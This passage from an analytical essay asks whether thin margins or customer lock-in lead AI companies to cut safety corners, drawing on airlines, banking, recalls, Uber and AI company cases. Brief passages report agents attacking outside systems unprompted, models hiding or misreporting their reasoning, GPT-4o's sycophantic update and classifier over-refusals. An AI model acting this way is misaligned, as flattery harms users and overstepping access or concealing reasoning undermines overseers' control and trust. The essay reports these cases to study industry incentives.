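However, the comparison with AI is weak. Everyone on a plane notices a delay and can post about it in a minute, while testing an AI system for rare errors takes skilled staff. The airline data also don't show whether complaints discipline companies, a question Miller (2016) raised when discussing an early version of the study.

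### Evidence from software and hospitals

Studies of how quickly companies fix security flaws come closer to measuring mitigation, but they disagree. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of software companies and found that competition led to faster fixes. In its account, pressure can come both from direct rivals and from companies in other markets that share the flaw. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied web browsers, which are free to use and earn money from advertising, and found that companies fixed flaws faster when the market was more concentrated. Neither study tests lock-in directly, because switching can be easy even in a concentrated market, as it is with browsers.

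Hospital software offers some evidence on independent checks. Epic supplies electronic health records to about half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before several outside studies found that it performed poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's prediction tools generally scored lower in outside tests than in the company's own figures. Burnat and Davidson propose measuring this kind of gap.

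Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions at four health systems. They measured how often each version gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The old version did so 65 to 84% of the time and the new one 82 to 92%, but most of the new version's alerts were still false alarms at the setting they tested.

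The improvement fits the prediction that outside evidence leads suppliers to do more to reduce harm, even when customers would find it hard to leave. But Epic might have improved the model anyway, and each hospital had adjusted the new version using its own patients' data. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025, so they had not benefited from the improvement.

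A direct test of the model would need data on switching costs, monitoring and harm for the same customers. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses a survey of 2,174 hospitals that includes some of this data. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 53% monitored most or all of it after installation. The survey also asked whether the AI came from the hospital's records supplier, another company or its own staff. Researchers could check whether hospitals monitor AI less when it comes from their records supplier, then compare error rates. They would need to account for hospital size and budget, because a small hospital may be both more locked in and less able to pay for monitoring.

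A better test would be a rule change that gave customers in one region the right to move their AI work cheaply. The model predicts that these customers would monitor more and that their suppliers would fix problems faster than suppliers elsewhere. The EU's ban on cloud switching charges from January 2027 could be a partial test for businesses that run AI through a cloud provider.

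## Whether low margins lead companies to cut corners on safety

US airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, and heavily indebted companies recall more products. Studies of banks have reached different conclusions on whether competition makes them take more risks. Low margins could make some AI safeguards hard to afford, but the best-documented safety lapses resulted more from competition to build better models and attract users than from low prices.

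### Two opposed predictions

A safeguard that costs $1 per customer uses up a tenth of a $10 margin but all of a $1 margin. A company that is short of cash may put off a safeguard that would pay for itself, because it cannot borrow the money. Its owners also have less to lose. If a company worth $50 million causes a $1 billion accident, its owners lose $50 million and other people bear the rest.

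The opposite prediction starts from future profits. A company that cares only about money should pay for a safeguard when:

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of an accident × the company's loss if it happens

Suppose a $10 million safeguard cuts the chance of a ruinous accident from 3% to 2%. A company with $2 billion of future profits would save an expected $20 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the company had only $500 million of future profits, the expected saving would be $5 million and it would not buy the safeguard.

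Lock-in raises an AI supplier's future profits but makes customers less likely to leave after an accident. Which effect is stronger depends on how serious the accident is, as these invented figures show:

| | Future profits | Share lost after an ordinary accident | Loss from an ordinary accident | Loss from an accident that closes the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can leave easily | $500 million | 60% | $300 million | $500 million |
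| Customers are locked in | $2 billion | 10% | $200 million | $2 billion |

A supplier whose customers are locked in has less reason to prevent everyday failures but more reason to prevent a disaster that would end its business. It would still ignore any damage from such a disaster beyond what it could be made to pay for.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have some of the longest records for studying this question. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline, such as safer aircraft.

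In Rose's study of airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is only weakly distinguishable from chance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This counts against the explanation that some airlines are both profitable and safe just because they have good managers.

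The effect seems to come from smaller airlines. Rose's estimates imply that they have about 15 to 20% fewer accidents for the same rise in margin, while she found no clear effect at the largest airlines. Accidents are too rare to establish this difference, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no serious harm, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3% fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines it was associated with more reported incidents, although safety-conscious companies may report more of what goes wrong.

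Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may have watched the large airlines more closely, or that those airlines may have been able to borrow more easily when profits fell. The first explanation would be more useful for AI, because it would mean that a regulator can prevent a fall in profits from making a company less safe.

Her data also cover a natural experiment in price competition, when the US government stopped controlling air fares in 1978. She found no increase in accident risk afterwards. Weak profits may have made particular airlines less safe, but price competition didn't visibly make flying more dangerous overall.

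According to Brigham Young University, however, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Managers who are close to a target may have the strongest reason to trim spending, even if they don't think of it as cutting safety. If that applies to AI, a newly listed company about to miss its quarterly forecast could be a greater safety concern than one with enormous planned losses.

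### Competition and risk in banking

The main test of the future-profits argument comes from banking. Governments guarantee most deposits, so depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is taking dangerous risks. The US had guaranteed deposits for about fifty years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why the problems hadn't appeared sooner.

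Keeley argued that competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, its license to operate in a protected market. With less future profit to lose, he argued, banks made riskier loans and kept less capital to absorb losses. *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (Keeley, 1988), an earlier version of the paper, describes the data, which cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He found that risk rose as charter values fell.

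Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the wider evidence "mixed" and identified a way that less competition can make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors can charge more interest. Its borrowers then need bigger profits to repay their loans, so they take bigger risks, which makes the bank's loans riskier. A later empirical study by Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no trade-off between competition and stability.

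*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) replied that lower interest rates also reduce banks' income from repaid loans, which they need to cover losses on bad ones. In the paper's model, a little competition usually makes banks safer, but a lot makes them more likely to fail. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, thin margins lead banks to choose safer loans because they are closer to failure. The banks still become more fragile overall because they have less income to absorb losses.

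Havránek and Žigraiová's *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability on average. The results depend on how researchers define both terms and which methods they use. Keeley's result is therefore weak support for the claim that lock-in would make AI companies more careful. The comparison with banks also covers only failures that could close a company. A bank that fails loses all its future profits, whereas an AI supplier whose model gives one hospital bad advice may lose very little.

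### Debt and product recalls

Research on recalls supports the first prediction more clearly. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product. Their recalls were also more frequent and more severe.

Poor management could cause both debt and defects, so Kini and colleagues looked at two events that cut the cash flow of whole industries for reasons no single company controlled. They also compared companies at the start of the financial crisis. The companies had not chosen the timing of the crisis, and those with more debt about to fall due had more recalls afterwards.

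Recalls are an imperfect measure of defects, because they require a company to admit a defect. They are also expensive, so a company in financial trouble has a strong reason to avoid them. The real difference in defects could therefore be larger than the difference in recalls.

A company can have large debts or none, whether its margins are thin or wide. Anthropic has a high gross margin, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If its sales fell well short of its plans, those commitments could put it under the kind of pressure that Kini and colleagues studied, whatever it charged per token.

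### Uber's choices about passenger safety

In 2014 Uber, which was selling rides below cost, added a $1 "safe rides fee" to many US trips and told passengers that the money would support background checks and other safety work. Isaac (2019) reported in *Super Pumped*, a history of the company, that Uber devised the fee mainly to increase its margin and never set the money aside for safety. Price competition is a plausible cause, because Uber was trying to reduce its losses without raising its advertised fares.

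*Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a New York Times investigation, examined the company's later decisions. Uber received 400,181 US reports of sexual assault or misconduct from 2017 to 2022, about one for every 16,000 trips. The company said around three-quarters were less serious, such as unwanted comments. Steel reported that Uber had tested measures including video recording and matching women with female drivers, but had delayed them or left them optional.

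Cost was one consideration, but Uber also wanted to keep growing and to keep treating its drivers as independent contractors, which can become harder if a company tells them how to work. It began letting women in the US request female drivers in the summer of 2025, two years after its first operating profit, which suggests that losses were not the main obstacle.

### What safety classifiers add to the bill

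Safety classifiers are models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as those that could help someone build a biological weapon. They add to the cost of running an AI system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference. They also caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, which annoys customers.

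*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the extra cost of running its safety classifiers to about 1%. The newer system screens every conversation with a cheap check and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, which brings in $20,000 a month. Whether the supplier can afford classifiers depends on how close the plan already is to break-even:

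| Added computing cost | Left if serving them costs $19,000 | Left if serving them costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| 1% | $810 | $16,970 |
| 20% | minus $2,800 | $16,400 |

At 20%, classifiers turn the low-margin plan into a loss but take less than 4% of what the high-margin plan earns. At 1%, both plans stay profitable. More generally, if g is the gross margin before classifiers, the largest added cost that a plan can absorb without losing money is:

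g / (1 − g)

Classifiers would eliminate the gross profit on the low-margin plan, which has a 5% gross margin, if they raised serving costs by about 5%. At OpenAI's 2025 gross margin of 33%, the increase would have to be 49%. Classifiers would therefore be most likely to push a supplier into a loss on its heaviest flat-rate subscribers and its free users. On the $200 Claude plan, a 1% overhead would lower break-even utilization from 10% to 9.9%, and a 20% overhead would lower it to 8.3%.

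One percent of OpenAI's total inference spending in 2025 was about $88 million, and 20% was about $1.8 billion. Even the larger amount is less than a tenth of that year's operating loss, but it would have been an obvious place to look for savings.

When machines are full, a 20% overhead also leaves room for 17% fewer customer requests.

Price competition could therefore tempt a company to drop a classifier that adds 20% to costs, but is much less likely to do so if the classifier adds 1%. Anthropic seems to have responded to the expense by looking for a cheaper safeguard rather than going without one. The figures come from Anthropic itself and leave out the cost of the researchers, testers and delays that safety work also requires.

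### Shorter testing and the cost of waiting

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models. It had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

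Some of the reduction in testing time may have been harmless, since software can repeat in hours what once took people weeks. But automation can't fully replace the time testers need to find problems nobody thought to look for. The people Criddle interviewed blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with rivals, which suggests the cause was the race for capability rather than price competition. A six-month testing period would now be longer than the four months GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's leading model.

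In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. A rival's low prices would not trigger that clause.

Wide margins can make it more expensive to delay a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, a six-week delay loses the company about $1.5 billion in sales. With a gross margin of 85%, that means losing nearly $1.3 billion in gross profit, compared with $150 million at a margin of 10%. Wide margins therefore strengthen the temptation to release early, although they also make it easier to afford a safeguard that runs on every request.

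Companies have announced several changes since Criddle's report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to.

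In a November essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

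He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The delay is some evidence that a company will give up some of its lead for safety, although Anthropic alone decided the delay's length and described its purpose. The delay also happened during a price war, so price competition evidently didn't prevent it.

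Neither change shows whether testers now get enough time before a release. Evaluators inside a company can find this out more easily than those who receive a finished model a few days before launch.

### When flattery keeps users coming back

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The model praised bad ideas and could encourage people's doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

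*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an OpenAI update made a model more prone to flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update. OpenAI launched the model without having tested specifically for flattery.

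Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added a commercial reason in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. They reported that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT the next day. They also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff of a goal to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

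People seem to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that selects models by popularity can therefore end up with one that flatters users, even if nobody intends it.

Low prices explain little of this. ChatGPT had no advertising at the time, so a free user who chatted for longer only cost OpenAI more. But people who return often are more likely to subscribe, and a growing audience helps a company raise money. OpenAI was competing for users' attention, which is different from competing on price or model capability.

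Advertising can make extra messages from free users profitable. Suppose a free user sends 100 messages a month, each costing 0.4 cents to answer, and a more flattering model gets the user to send 10 more. Without advertising, the supplier loses another 4 cents. If advertising brings in 0.6 cents per message, the supplier earns 2 cents on those 10 messages. Across a billion free users, the more flattering model would then earn the supplier an extra $20 million a month.

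Replacing a subsidy with advertising revenue could weaken safety even as it improves margins, because advertising rewards longer use. A monthly subscription rewards keeping people subscribed, but usually not keeping them talking, since longer conversations cost the supplier more. Charging by the token also rewards longer use, but a business that pays the bill has more reason to object to it than someone chatting for free.

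OpenAI withdrew the update even though early users had liked it. The flattery was easy to see, and people mocked it publicly within days. A subtler change that made people slightly more attached to a chatbot could raise the same metrics without attracting attention.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has told investors that it may put other interests ahead of theirs. According to its stock-market filing, it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. These arrangements should protect managers who accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they don't require managers to do that.

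The filing is more cautious about slowing down. Mowshowitz reads it as committing Anthropic to outside evaluators while making other limits on the pace of AI depend on the whole industry. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. In his view, Anthropic also plays down in the filing how much it would give up for safety. A company has reason to reassure investors just before it sells them shares, so the filing may understate what Anthropic's managers are willing to do for safety.

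The six-week delay announced a month later was unilateral but small compared with a lasting slowdown. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He describes the obstacle as the fear that less careful developers, including authoritarian states, would get ahead. Higher prices wouldn't remove that fear, and the extra revenue could pay for faster AI development.

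Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that companies can also start a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

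In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the recruiting effect is useful but doubts that it justifies the strategy. By trying to lead on capability as well as safety, Anthropic encourages its rivals to speed up too. He also says that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage probably matters here. Rivals can copy a published safety test at little expense, but copying a six-week delay could make them fall behind their competitors.

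Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and many employees no longer believed that their company's strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some sources said that advanced models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it, which would make short tests less reliable.

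An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The sources' fears are evidence of pressure inside the companies, but not of a decision to release an unsafe model. They also concern profits from the most powerful models, which customers want for their capabilities, and have little to do with cheap access to older models.

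### Why comparing OpenAI and Anthropic proves little

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI was still making large losses. Anthropic then delayed a model, and OpenAI had the more serious incident with its agents. These events alone don't show that profits made Anthropic more careful.

But the two companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, whereas most of ChatGPT's users are consumers who pay nothing. Anthropic's founders also made safety part of its purpose long before it made a profit. Its reputation for safety may even have helped it win business customers, in which case its caution led to its profits rather than resulting from them. And its profits didn't prevent its own agents from also breaking into outside systems during tests.

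A better test would be to follow each company over time, as Rose did with airlines. Anthropic, for example, moved from an operating loss to a profit and back during 2026. If low margins lead it to cut corners, its testing should have become shorter, or its safeguards weaker, after the loss-making quarters. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of margins from the effect of a rival's new model, which could be released in the same quarter.
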